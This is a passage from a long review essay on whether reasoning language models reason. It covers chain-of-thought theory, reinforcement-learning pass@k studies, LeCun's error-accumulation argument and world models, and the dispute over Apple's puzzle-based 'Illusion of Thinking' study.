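A mathematical result that Zhou and three co-authors published in early 2024 supports this reply. A transformer of fixed size can solve any problem that a circuit of T simple logic gates can solve, provided it writes a number of intermediate tokens proportional to T. It can use these tokens to record the results of the gates one after another. If it has to answer at once, it may need an enormous number of layers or be unable to solve the problem. So a critic who said that a model cannot reason deeply in a single step was right, and could consistently say that a model with a long chain of thought can. However,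 the theorem shows only that suitable parameters exist, and training might not find them.

The theorem supports the distinction between answering at once and reasoning at length. It does not support the claim that reasoning models are something other than language models, or the earlier claim that autoregressive generation as such cannot produce reasoning, because it is about autoregressive generation. Sanfilippo was therefore right about critics who had made the earlier claim and then treated R1 as an exception. He was too quick to include those who had objected only to models that answer immediately, or who had said that scaling up pretraining would not be enough.

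Sanfilippo has also used the word "search" loosely. In another post on his blog, antirez, at the end of 2025, he described chain of thought as partly "a form of internal search", meaning that writing down relevant ideas helps the model find a better answer. If that counts as search, he and Chollet disagree more about whether it makes the models a new kind of system than about what the models do.

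### New abilities or better odds

Sanfilippo's claim about pretraining raises the testable question of whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve problems it could not solve before, or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared pretrained "base" models with versions trained further with reinforcement learning, giving both up to 1,024 attempts at each problem.

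Their measure was pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 1%, pass@1 is 1% but pass@128 is 72%. A model can therefore look hopeless on one attempt and quite capable on many. An invented example with two problems shows how the ranking of two models can reverse:

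| Model | Chance on problem A | Chance on problem B | pass@1 | pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5% | 5% | 5% | 99.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in nearly all their tests, which covered mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. When the researchers trained a model themselves, the share of training problems it solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26% to 43%, while the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

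Some of the correct answers could have been lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. To check, the team read the chains of thought behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the base model had solved 25 problems that it usually got wrong, and for 24 of them at least one chain was sound. On AIME the same was true of five problems out of six, and one more was too unclear to judge. These numbers are small, but programming problems, where guessing won't pass a full set of tests, showed the same overall pattern.

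Yue and colleagues also measured the probability that the base model assigned to the trained model's responses. It was about as high as for the responses the base model was most likely to produce itself. They concluded that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the base models. This check used only two AIME problems, so it supports the conclusion rather weakly. By contrast, a small model fine-tuned on R1's chains of thought beat its base model at every number of attempts, which suggests that imitating a stronger model can add abilities.

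A skeptic can cite the study as evidence that reinforcement learning creates no new reasoning. It also fits Kambhampati's description of reasoning models as better generators. But the same data count against the older view that pretrained models only retrieve. If a base model can write a sound solution to a hard mathematics problem once in a hundred attempts, then pretraining gave it some ability to reason, as Sanfilippo and Zhou maintained. Zhou's slides give the example of a child who has three apples and whose father has two more than the child. When a pretrained model was asked for the total, its most likely answer was 5, the father's share. Several of its less likely responses worked through the sum and reached 8.

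A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts is also of little use unless someone can pick out the correct attempt. Raising that rate from 1% to 90% is a huge practical gain, whether or not it counts as a new ability.

The study's main limitation is its scale. Its largest model had 32 billion parameters, and some of the models were trained only on standard mathematics datasets. The team left open whether much longer training would change the result. In May 2025, *ProRL*, by Liu, Diao and colleagues at the chipmaker Nvidia, reported that it did. They trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mix of tasks, including logic puzzles. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where its base model failed no matter how many attempts it was given. The improvement was largest on tasks where the base model had performed worst.

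Later work partly explains the disagreement. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) attributes the loss of coverage to interference: learning to solve some problems makes correct solutions to others less likely. The training favours solutions that were already probable and suppresses rare ones. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) used artificial problems so the researchers knew exactly what each model had seen. It found real gains with 128 attempts per problem when pretraining had left room for improvement and the practice problems were just beyond what the model could reliably do.

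Under the advantage formula, the model learns only from problems it solves in some but not all of its 16 attempts, so the choice of problems matters a great deal. As the model improves, it begins to solve harder problems some of the time and can learn from those too. This is why a curriculum usually moves from easier problems to harder ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that such training can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model.

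*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports a mixed answer. It examines 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model, always choosing the most likely token, got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. Given 64 random attempts at each problem, the base model solved all 29, and nearly a quarter of its individual attempts were correct. Much of what the model learned from short training was how to format its answers, while longer training modestly improved its reasoning. The paper also identifies a small set of internal features that the model relied on for arithmetic. Switching them off badly damaged its accuracy, but adding them to the base model reproduced only a small part of the gain from training.

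## LeCun's argument that errors accumulate, before and after reasoning models

DeepSeek-R1 writes its chain of thought one token at a time, as earlier language models wrote their answers. LeCun had the most at stake of the five critics, because he had argued that this procedure itself makes long answers unreliable. Reasoning models write very long answers, so they were a hard test of his argument.

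He set the argument out in 2023, in a series of posts on Twitter and on a slide. Let e be the probability that a token takes the text out of what he called the tree of correct answers, whose branches are all the ways of continuing towards a correct answer. Suppose that e is the same for every token, that one slip makes the next neither more nor less likely, and that text which has left the tree never gets back. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

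P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 0.001, or one error per thousand tokens, a 1,000-token answer is correct about 37% of the time. At 56,000 tokens, the average length of o3-preview's attempts at an ARC puzzle, the probability is about 5 × 10⁻²⁵. LeCun granted that training could reduce e, but he thought the problem would remain until someone built fluent language models that were not autoregressive.

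His preferred alternative was an energy-based model, in which a network gives a whole answer a single score, called its energy, that is lower for better answers. *Why Energy-Based Models?* (2026) explains the trade-off. Turning these scores into probabilities requires adding up a term for every possible answer, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ answers of 100 tokens. An autoregressive model replaces this impossible sum with 100 small ones, each over the vocabulary, but it has to choose each token before it has produced the rest of the answer. LeCun's system would need only the answer with the lowest energy, not the probabilities, but finding that answer is also a hard search problem.

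### Why a mistake need not be final

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions the three assumptions: a constant error rate, independent errors and no repair. The last matters most. Suppose instead that text which has gone off track gets back on track with probability c at each token. Over a long text, slips and repairs have to balance. If s is the share of time on track, then s × e = (1 − s) × c, and so

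s = c / (e + c)

With e = 0.001 and c = 0.01, s is 0.01 / 0.011, or about 91%. A model with this repair rate takes 100 tokens on average to detect and fix a mistake. The table shows the probability that the model is on track at the end of the text, with e = 0.001 in every case.

| Tokens | No repair | Slow repair (c = 0.001) | Faster repair (c = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 91% | 94% |
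| 1,000 | 37% | 57% | 91% |
| 56,000 | effectively 0% | 50% | 91% |

Even slow repair stops accuracy from falling towards zero as the text gets longer.

LeCun's definition of the tree doesn't specify whether it includes texts that make an error and then correct it. For example, a chain of thought that gives 17 × 3 as 41, then corrects it to 51, can still end in the right answer. If such texts belong to the tree, writing "41" doesn't take the text out of it, and e is much smaller than the rate of ordinary mistakes. If they don't belong, the formula gives the probability that a text contains no errors, which is a stricter standard than a chain of thought needs to meet.

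Earlier models were weak at repairing their errors. GPT-4 rejected correct answers when it checked its own graph colourings, and in the two-state model such false alarms increase e. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards tends to increase c, because it favours chains of thought in which the model catches its mistakes.

A commenter on *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*, an early rebuttal on the forum LessWrong, defended LeCun with a different mathematical argument. The commenter argued that if a model's probabilities differ at all from those of human writing, nearly all long texts it generates will be exponentially less likely to occur as human writing than texts people actually wrote. This may well be true, but it concerns how typical a text is of human writing, and a proof in a style no human would use can still be correct. A developer who rewards right answers also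 isn't training the model to imitate people.

### Evidence from long answers and long tasks

A high score on long answers can't refute the formula by itself, because LeCun can always suppose a smaller e. A model that never repaired its errors would need an error rate of about one in 195,000 tokens to get three out of four 56,000-token chains right, which is demanding but not absurd. A rise in accuracy when a model writes more is harder to reconcile with the formula. R1-Zero's accuracy rose as its chains grew longer, though training may also have reduced its error rate. The comparison between o1's effort settings is cleaner, and it shows that o1 scored higher on ARC when it wrote more.

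Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested the assumption that errors are independent. They gave models a long task in which each step was simply to look up some numbers and add them to a running total. Once the record of earlier steps contained mistakes, ordinary language models made more mistakes, and larger models had the same problem. LeCun's formula therefore understated the problem for these models, since it treats each token's risk of error as unaffected by earlier errors. But models trained to reason before answering largely avoided the effect. So LeCun had identified a real weakness of the models of 2023, and further training reduced it without changing how they generate text.

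LeCun's formula fits AI agents better, because they carry out a series of actions. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues at the evaluation group METR timed skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and then gave the same tasks to agents. In early 2025 the best agents completed about half of the tasks that took a person an hour. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) that a constant risk of failure per minute explains these results fairly well. This is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens, and it implies that an agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would complete 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour ones.

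But the half-life has grown. METR found that the length of tasks agents could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and it has kept growing. The models were autoregressive throughout, so autoregressive generation does not by itself determine how fast failures accumulate. Some failures are also harder to repair than others. A model can correct a wrong sentence in its chain of thought, but an agent that has deleted the wrong file may have no way to restore it.

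Miranda proposes testing LeCun's curve against the one with repair by fitting both to the success rates of models working with a program that checks each step, but gives no results. If the curve with repair fits better, the useful comparison is between language models with and without a checker, and there is less reason to abandon autoregressive generation.

### What LeCun said about o1, o3 and R1

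Before o1, LeCun objected both to scaling and to how language models generate text. In October 2023, he posted that autoregressive models had very limited reasoning and planning abilities, and that more size and data would not fix this (LeCun, 2023). In slides for a March 2024 talk at Harvard, he listed "Reasoning, planning, math" among the things such models were not good for (LeCun, 2024). One reason he gave was that they perform a constant number of computational steps between input and output.

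Reasoning models did not noticeably change what LeCun said in public. A few weeks after o1 came out, TechCrunch reported in *Meta’s AI chief says world models are key to ‘human-level AI’* (2024) that he still denied that AI models truly reason or plan. He thought systems that could do so might be a decade away. At Davos in January 2025, the month of R1's release, he named the same four missing abilities as in the Fridman interview: understanding the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning, and planning. According to the World Economic Forum transcript, he also predicted a new paradigm for AI architectures within three to five years.

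LeCun was still presenting the error argument in February 2025, at the AI Action Summit in Paris. MCnad, in *Are LLMs Really Doomed?*, notes that LeCun qualified it by "assuming independence of errors" and replies that this assumption is the argument's flaw. LeCun had already called independence "a very strong assumption" in the Fridman interview, but he kept using the formula after R1's published chains of thought had shown a model correcting its own earlier mistakes.

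Another account of a Paris talk, by the business school HEC Paris, quotes LeCun as saying that "we need to abandon generative models, as well as reinforcement-learning". The article presents o1 and R1 as examples of what he was rejecting, but the writer made that connection, not LeCun. The slogan was not a reaction to those models, since Fridman had already asked him about it in March 2024, before either was released.

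LeCun's claim about computation has held up least well. According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), a summary of a public conversation in July 2025, he was still saying that language models use a fixed amount of computation for every response. He had been more careful with Fridman, saying that computation was proportional to the number of tokens. That version remains true, but it is no longer an objection, because reasoning models write more tokens when a problem is harder.

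By December 2025, LeCun explicitly included the newer training methods in his criticism. In *EP20* of the podcast The Information Bottleneck (2025), he described the supposed path to superintelligence as language models plus synthetic data, human instruction and "new tweaks on RL", and called it "complete bullshit".

The documented remark in which LeCun comes closest to saying that reasoning models are not language models is in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with James Manyika, a senior executive at Google, published in the journal *Dædalus*. The two discuss systems in which a language model writes many candidate answers and a separate network rates them and picks the best. LeCun calls these systems "no longer pure LLMs", but he does not name o1, o3 or R1.

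The distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't exempt R1 from his argument. R1 writes a single chain of thought with no network to judge it, so by his own criterion it is a pure language model. LeCun mostly kept his thesis as it was and said little about the evidence against it, whereas Kambhampati's group had protected theirs by giving the new systems a different name.

### Planning with a world model

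LeCun defines reasoning as a search for an answer that satisfies some objective. The search needs one component to propose candidate answers and another to evaluate them. In the *Dædalus* conversation, he says producing many token sequences and rating them is a "very primitive form" of such a search. In an interview with Gamble in *AI for the Real World*, he calls chain of thought "a very, very inefficient way of coercing autoregressive prediction systems" to approach reasoning. Gamble works for an investor in LeCun's company.

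Calling the method inefficient is a weaker criticism than saying, as LeCun did to Fridman, that language models "certainly can't plan", because an inefficient method can still succeed. He also tends to define planning as a procedure, producing an output through optimisation. Under that definition, a correct plan for a new problem with hundreds of blocks is no evidence that the model planned. The definition may help an engineer choose what to build, but it makes his claim very hard to test without looking inside the model.

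LeCun would rather run the search in an abstract, continuous representation. A program searching through text can only try discrete tokens, but in a continuous representation it can calculate which small change to a plan would improve its score, make that change and repeat. This could be much faster if someone can train a good representation and a reliable score.

The central component is a world model, which predicts what will happen if the system takes a given action. LeCun defined it this way in an April 2026 talk reported by Brown University (2026). If sₜ is the state of the world at time t and aₜ is an action, then

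sₜ₊₁ = F(sₜ, aₜ)

where F is the learned model. To plan, the system imagines a sequence of actions, applies F after each one, and looks for the sequence whose final state comes closest to the goal. LeCun's standard example is a trip from his office in New York to Paris. Nobody plans it muscle by muscle. A traveller first decides to get to the airport and catch a plane, then breaks "get to the airport" into taking the lift and finding a taxi. He calls this hierarchical planning, and he told Fridman that nobody knew how to train a system to do it.

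World models accumulate errors too. Each application of F starts from the previous prediction, so an error in the first prediction carries over into the second. LeCun acknowledges in *Dædalus* that detailed predictions get harder over longer periods, and proposes more abstract predictions for the distant future. A system can also observe the world again after acting and revise its plan. These are sensible remedies, but a language model can also outline a solution before filling in the details and read the output of a program it has just run. If errors can be managed in a world model, their accumulation is a poor reason to rule out language models.

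LeCun's other reason is that the physical world isn't made up of discrete tokens. A language model assigns probabilities to a finite vocabulary, but nobody knows how to assign them to every possible next frame of a video. His example is a pen balanced upright on a hand. Anyone can predict that it will fall when released, but not in which direction. A system trained to predict every pixel has to learn details that no one could predict, and LeCun says his own attempts to build such systems failed for about ten years.

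His answer is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder network turns the input into an abstract representation, and a predictor network predicts the representation of a missing or future part of the input. Engineers train both together so that the encoder keeps what is useful for prediction and drops the rest. The falling pen might become "lying on the floor", with no direction specified. The main danger, which training has to prevent, is collapse, in which the encoder gives every input the same representation and prediction becomes perfect but useless.

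### The debate with Adam Brown and the move to AMI Labs

The Decoder reported on a public debate in which LeCun defended this view against Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind. Brown compared next-token prediction to evolution, where a simple rule applied at a huge scale produces complex results. He said that language models had solved Mathematical Olympiad problems that were not in their training data, and that researchers had found circuits for mathematics inside the networks. He saw no sign that progress was levelling off. LeCun replied that language models lacked an understanding of physical reality, and that no robot could clear a dinner table or fill a dishwasher.

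Brown's and LeCun's arguments mostly address different questions. Brown's examples are good evidence against the claim that token prediction cannot produce reasoning, but they are weak evidence about physical tasks such as loading a dishwasher. LeCun's example shows that something is missing from robotics, but not that token prediction is the cause. He still objected to autoregressive token prediction, as he had in 2023, but according to The Decoder his main reason was now that a finite list of tokens cannot represent a continuous world.

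He also returned to his comparison between what a four-year-old has seen and what a language model has read, but with different numbers. He had told Fridman that the child took in fifty times as much data. In the Brown debate and in Gamble's interview, he put the child's total at about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly the same as the text. His new estimate of what the eye takes in is more realistic, and training sets have grown. But text is no longer the smaller source, so instead of saying that there is too little of it, he now has to make the respectable argument that the kind of data matters, as does how efficiently children learn from it.

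LeCun announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta after twelve years. His new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, is building world models for industrial control, robotics, healthcare and wearable devices. In his announcement, quoted in Fortune (2025), he said he aimed to build systems with the four abilities he had told Fridman were missing. He now has a commercial interest in the claim that language models are a dead end, though he held that view long before he founded the company.

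World models have yet to show that they can do for physical tasks what language models have done for text. Marcus agrees with much of LeCun's criticism of language models, but in *Marcus weighs in (mostly) for LeCun* he objects that years of work on JEPA at Meta had produced little more than a handful of papers. He also calls JEPA another opaque neural network that doesn't lend itself to reasoning. The first objection is stronger, since language models have shown that an opaque network can reason if it is well trained.

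### Mathematics, and where the weight of the case lies

LeCun's view of language models' ability in mathematics has changed most. In the March 2024 slides, he listed mathematics among the things they could not do well. In his 2026 interview with Gamble, he names coding and mathematics as the two domains where language models work, because reasoning in those domains is based on "the mere manipulation of symbols." He does not mention his earlier view. According to Video Highlight's *Yann LeCun on What Comes After LLMs*, an automated summary of another interview that year, he still considers the models weak at the creative side of mathematics.

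The explanation is plausible, and it fits what LeCun had already told Fridman in 2024, that machines find chess and integrals easy compared with clearing a table, an observation known as Moravec's paradox. But he also claimed that autoregressive models cannot really reason, which their success in mathematics contradicts. A mathematical proof is also a long chain in which one uncorrected error invalidates the whole argument, so accumulating errors should do the most damage there. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that in November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of computer-checkable code. The checking program can catch errors but cannot supply ideas, so although Alpöge contributed too, the result makes it hard to argue that such models have a creative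 limit.

LeCun made his arguments about accumulating errors and the physical world from the start, so it would be unfair to say that he turned to the second only after the first had failed. His 2023 slide on accumulating errors came from his opening statement in a debate about whether language models need sensory grounding, according to *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, a page of Japanese notes that reproduces his posts. In the Fridman interview, his longest account of his views before o1, he began with the physical world and reached accumulating errors only after more than an hour.

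LeCun's emphasis did shift, however. When Manyika asked about the limitations of language models, LeCun listed three: they cannot usefully predict every detail of noisy data, they lack a world model to plan with, and training them on expert answers becomes too expensive as the range of questions grows. He did not list accumulating errors. R1-Zero had already weakened the third complaint for problems a program can check, by learning to reason without expert answers, and LeCun accepts in the same conversation that programs and proofs can be checked automatically. The first two complaints are mainly about the physical world, where reasoning models have demonstrated much less. LeCun had good grounds for dropping the error argument but has not said that it was wrong.

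## June 2025: puzzle failures and the meaning of reasoning traces

In June 2025, six researchers at Apple reported an abrupt failure that looked like what LeCun's formula predicts. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on puzzles that get longer while the rules stay the same. The models solved the small versions, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to almost nothing. The researchers also read the models' chains of thought, often called reasoning traces, and criticised the models' working as well as their answers. Kambhampati's group was meanwhile arguing that a trace can raise accuracy without describing how the model reached its answer. Both lines of work shifted attention from whether language models solve hard problems to how they do it.

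### Four puzzles and three regimes

Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of discs, with the largest at the bottom. The solver moves the stack to the third peg one disc at a time and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers have to change places in a row with one empty space. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. Blocks World is the block-stacking problem that Kambhampati's group had used. In this version, the solver has to interleave two stacks into one.

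| Puzzle | What grows | Fewest moves | Where models failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | n discs | 2ⁿ − 1 | about 8 discs (255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | n checkers of each colour | (n + 1)² − 1 | about 4 of each (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | n pairs | 11 for three pairs | mostly from 3 pairs |
| Blocks World | n blocks | roughly proportional to n | by 30 blocks |

The models had to write out every move without tools, and a simulator checked the list. One illegal move failed the attempt, but a solution didn't have to be the shortest possible. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size. Shojaee and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its thinking mode, with ordinary counterparts built on the same networks, and allowed all of them up to 64,000 tokens. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini, but only on its answers, because OpenAI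 hides its reasoning traces.

The results fell into three regimes. On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, with fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better, even when the ordinary ones could spend the same number of tokens on repeated attempts. On the largest, both kinds failed. The middle regime favours the reasoning models. Yue and colleagues had found that ordinary models catch up on mathematics problems given enough attempts. The Apple team saw the same on one standard set of mathematics problems, but not on the medium-sized puzzles.

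As the problems grew, the models at first wrote longer chains of thought, but near the point of collapse they wrote shorter ones, even though much of their token allowance was unused. The drop was steepest in o3-mini. Even when the prompt included the standard algorithm for Tower of Hanoi, so that a model only had to carry out the steps, accuracy collapsed at about the same puzzle size. In a message that Marcus quotes in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Mirzadeh stressed this result and wrote that the argument was that the models' process "is not logical and intelligent", rather than that people have no limits.

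### Listing the moves and knowing the method

The first objection concerned the length of the answers. To move n discs, a solver moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disc, and then moves the n − 1 back on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves, then

M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1

This gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, or M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1, so ten discs take 1,023 moves. Each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves but doesn't change the method. In the format the Apple team required, each move takes about ten tokens.

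| Discs | Moves | Tokens for the list |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 70 |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

From 13 discs on, the list of moves alone exceeds 64,000 tokens. The prompt also asked for complete lists during the reasoning, so a model that followed this instruction would have to write the list at least twice and would run out of tokens at 12 discs. The first version of the study included larger towers, which Shojaee and colleagues have since removed.

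However, output limits cannot explain the collapse at eight discs, because the full list of moves takes only 2,550 tokens. The first illegal move also came early, rather than near the end as it would if the model had run out of room. It came around move 40 or 50 of 255 with eight discs and around move 100 of 1,023 with ten. With 12 discs, Claude sometimes went wrong before move 50.

Lawrence Chan, of the evaluation group METR, reran part of the experiment and read what the models wrote. In *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning*, Chan reports that with nine or more discs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would write that the task needed too many tokens to do by hand, give the correct algorithm, and then write a wrong list of moves without working them out. This explains the shorter chains of thought and probably many of the early errors, since a list written without any working will soon contain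 an illegal move. Chan also argued that supplying the algorithm made no difference because the models already knew it.

Shojaee and colleagues reply that supplying an algorithm also did not help with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle. But the algorithm they supplied for it is a general backtracking search, which tries each possible move and goes back when it gets stuck. A model that follows it still has to find the solution and may reach many dead ends, whereas the Tower of Hanoi algorithm specifies every move. The Checker Jumping test therefore does not distinguish a failure to carry out a solution from a failure to find one.

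### A joke with a correct objection in it

The most widely shared reply was Alex Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). Lawsen, who worked at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, had Anthropic's model Claude Opus write most of it. An early version listed "C. Opus" as an author, as the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World reported in *Did Apple researchers overstate “The Illusion of Thinking” in reasoning models* (2025).

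Lawsen's best point was about River Crossing. With a boat that holds k people, n pairs can cross only if k is at least 4 or n is at most 2k − 1. A three-person boat can therefore take no more than five pairs across, but the Apple team had used one for six or more pairs and counted the models as failing. The team dropped those cases from the revised paper, explaining that the puzzle's "dynamics shift considerably" at six pairs because the boat has to be bigger. This is an indirect way of saying that the original problems had no solution. The team added that the models mostly failed from three pairs on anyway, and the problems with three to five pairs are solvable.

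Lawsen also asked several models to write a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs. They did so with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, but Lawsen gave no accuracy figures and acknowledged running too few trials for a statistical test. The result shows that the models know the algorithm, which Shojaee and colleagues do not deny. They point out that programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, and say they excluded tools for that reason. They compare this to a mathematics exam in which students have to integrate by hand although software could do it.

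The rest of the comment had serious mistakes. Lawsen first assumed that a model rewrites the whole list at every step, which put the limit at about seven discs, close to the observed collapse. Readers objected that models do not write this way, and the corrected limit is 12 or 13 discs. Lawsen also gave five tokens per move in the text but used ten in the formulas. Chan found unsupported claims about how hard two of the puzzles are for a computer, and at least one of those claims appears to be false. After the correction, Lawsen conceded that the collapse comes well before the limit and argued instead that the models stop early by choice, perhaps because they misjudge how much they can write.

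According to The Decoder, Lawsen later said that the comment was a joke full of errors and was alarmed by how far it had spread. In a passage reproduced in *Bluesky Thread* (Kellogg, 2025), Lawsen explains that a researcher had pointed out that reviewers regularly receive submissions of about this quality. Lawsen had meant the comment as obvious satire, but it looked like ordinary work, and "That's when I realised I'd messed up." Marcus and others took this admission as a reason to dismiss the comment. But the comment was right that six pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three people, and according to its statement of contributions, Lawsen noticed this, not Claude.

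### Careful repetitions

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both disputed puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable River Crossing problems. With a four-person boat, the model reliably solved problems with up to 100 pairs, which take about 200 crossings. It had most trouble with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, where few sequences of moves work. The larger boat makes even long solutions easy, because two pairs can repeatedly cross together and send one pair back with the boat. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of difficulty.

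The same team tested the output-limit explanation on Tower of Hanoi by asking for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the last one had reached. Gemini still began to fail at around eight discs. Two copies of the model taking turns struggled from four discs on, mostly making legal moves but going back and forth without finishing. The team ran only ten trials per size, and a model that starts in the middle of a solution has to work out where it is each time. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that the models failed only because the answer was too long to write. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also found that models asked for the whole solution at once failed at roughly seven or eight discs.

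A larger study, *Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026), sorted the failures by cause. It gave six reasoning models 270 Tower of Hanoi problems with up to 12 discs, all within the models' token limits. A panel of language models then checked each trace for statements that the task was too long or exceeded the model's capacity. The table shows the share of each model's failures in which it gave up in this way rather than trying and getting the answer wrong.

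| Model | Gave up | Tried and failed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66% | 34% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 42% | 58% |
| o4-mini | 20% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5% | 95% |

The two reasoning models that the Apple study focused on gave up more often than the other models, so Chan's explanation covers most of their failures on this puzzle. It does not apply to newer models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which usually tried the large towers and made mistakes.

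### Small errors that add up

LeCun's formula, which Lawsen had used in the models' defence, assumes independent errors and so predicts too gentle a decline to explain the mistakes. Marcus reads the Apple team's chart as showing Claude's success rate somewhat below 80% with seven discs and close to zero with eight. An eighth disc doubles the number of moves, so independent errors would roughly square the success rate, lowering 75%, for example, only to 56%.

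Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose a different formula. A transformer decides which earlier tokens matter for the next one through a mechanism called attention. In a long list of similar tokens, attention is always slightly off, and because the tokens are alike, the errors tend to push in the same direction and add up. The model writes a wrong token when the total crosses a threshold. Accuracy depends on the length of the task, c, on a noise rate, r, and on the number of directions in which an error can plausibly go. With two such directions, the formula reduces to

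accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r × c²))

To compare the two formulas, suppose that a model solves seven discs 75% of the time, and let c be the number of moves.

| Discs | Independent errors | Accumulating attention errors |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 87% | 99.6% |
| 7 | 75% | 75% |
| 8 | 56% | 29% |
| 9 | 31% | 8% |
| 10 | 10% | 2% |

The second curve stays near 100% and then drops steeply, which looks much more like a collapse, but no point on it corresponds to reasoning stopping. Raju and Netrapalli tested their formula on eight tasks, including Tower of Hanoi, with about 200,000 prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. It usually fitted well, but it deviated in some cases and failed completely in one. The formula for independent errors fitted poorly. Their account agrees with an experiment in which the Apple team made R1 always choose its most probable token. R1 still collapsed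 without the randomness, and it did slightly worse, failing at eight discs, where it had solved 18% of puzzles with random sampling.

Newer work suggests that this kind of weakness persists when a model cannot use tools. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) asked models to reconstruct a hidden logical formula one term at a time. They supplied all the earlier terms correctly, so a model could not fail because of its own earlier mistakes. But it had to cancel the effect of every earlier term before it could find the next one. Accuracy on that single step collapsed as the number of terms grew, although frontier models could handle more terms than small models before this happened. Accuracy did not collapse when the models could write and run code.

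These results support the claim that language models are unreliable at carrying out long, repetitive procedures exactly and without tools. That claim is narrower than the one in the Apple paper, which suggests possible "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". Chan accepts the narrower claim, but adds that he could not write out 1,023 moves without a mistake either and would write a program, as the models do. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Give Me a Reason(ing Model)*, also thought the experiments were fine if people described them accurately, and quoted a post with 12 million views that said Apple had "just proved" that reasoning models do not reason at all.

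### Traces that help without being right

The Apple team based its conclusion about the model's reasoning process partly on the traces. They extracted every candidate solution Claude wrote while working and checked each with the simulator. On easy puzzles, a correct solution often appeared early, and the model then explored wrong ones. On medium-sized puzzles, the correct solution came late, after several wrong ones. On hard puzzles, no correct solution appeared, and Claude often stuck with an early mistake. Shojaee and colleagues treat these patterns as evidence of how the model thinks.

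Kambhampati's group rejects that assumption. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) argues that a chain of thought is text that a model has learned to produce before its answer, and that calling it "thinking" brings in untested claims, such as that a correct trace accompanies or even causes a correct answer, or that a trace's length measures effort or difficulty. The paper notes that researchers described training that lengthened traces as teaching models to reason, and training that shortened them as teaching models to reason efficiently. It also criticizes attempts to make traces interpretable for mostly just making them look like English.

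The group tested the link between trace and answer by experiment. Valmeekam (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained transformers from scratch on problems that a conventional solver can handle. Because the solver follows a fixed procedure, its record of intermediate steps is a trace that a program can check line by line. The experiment compared three kinds of training:

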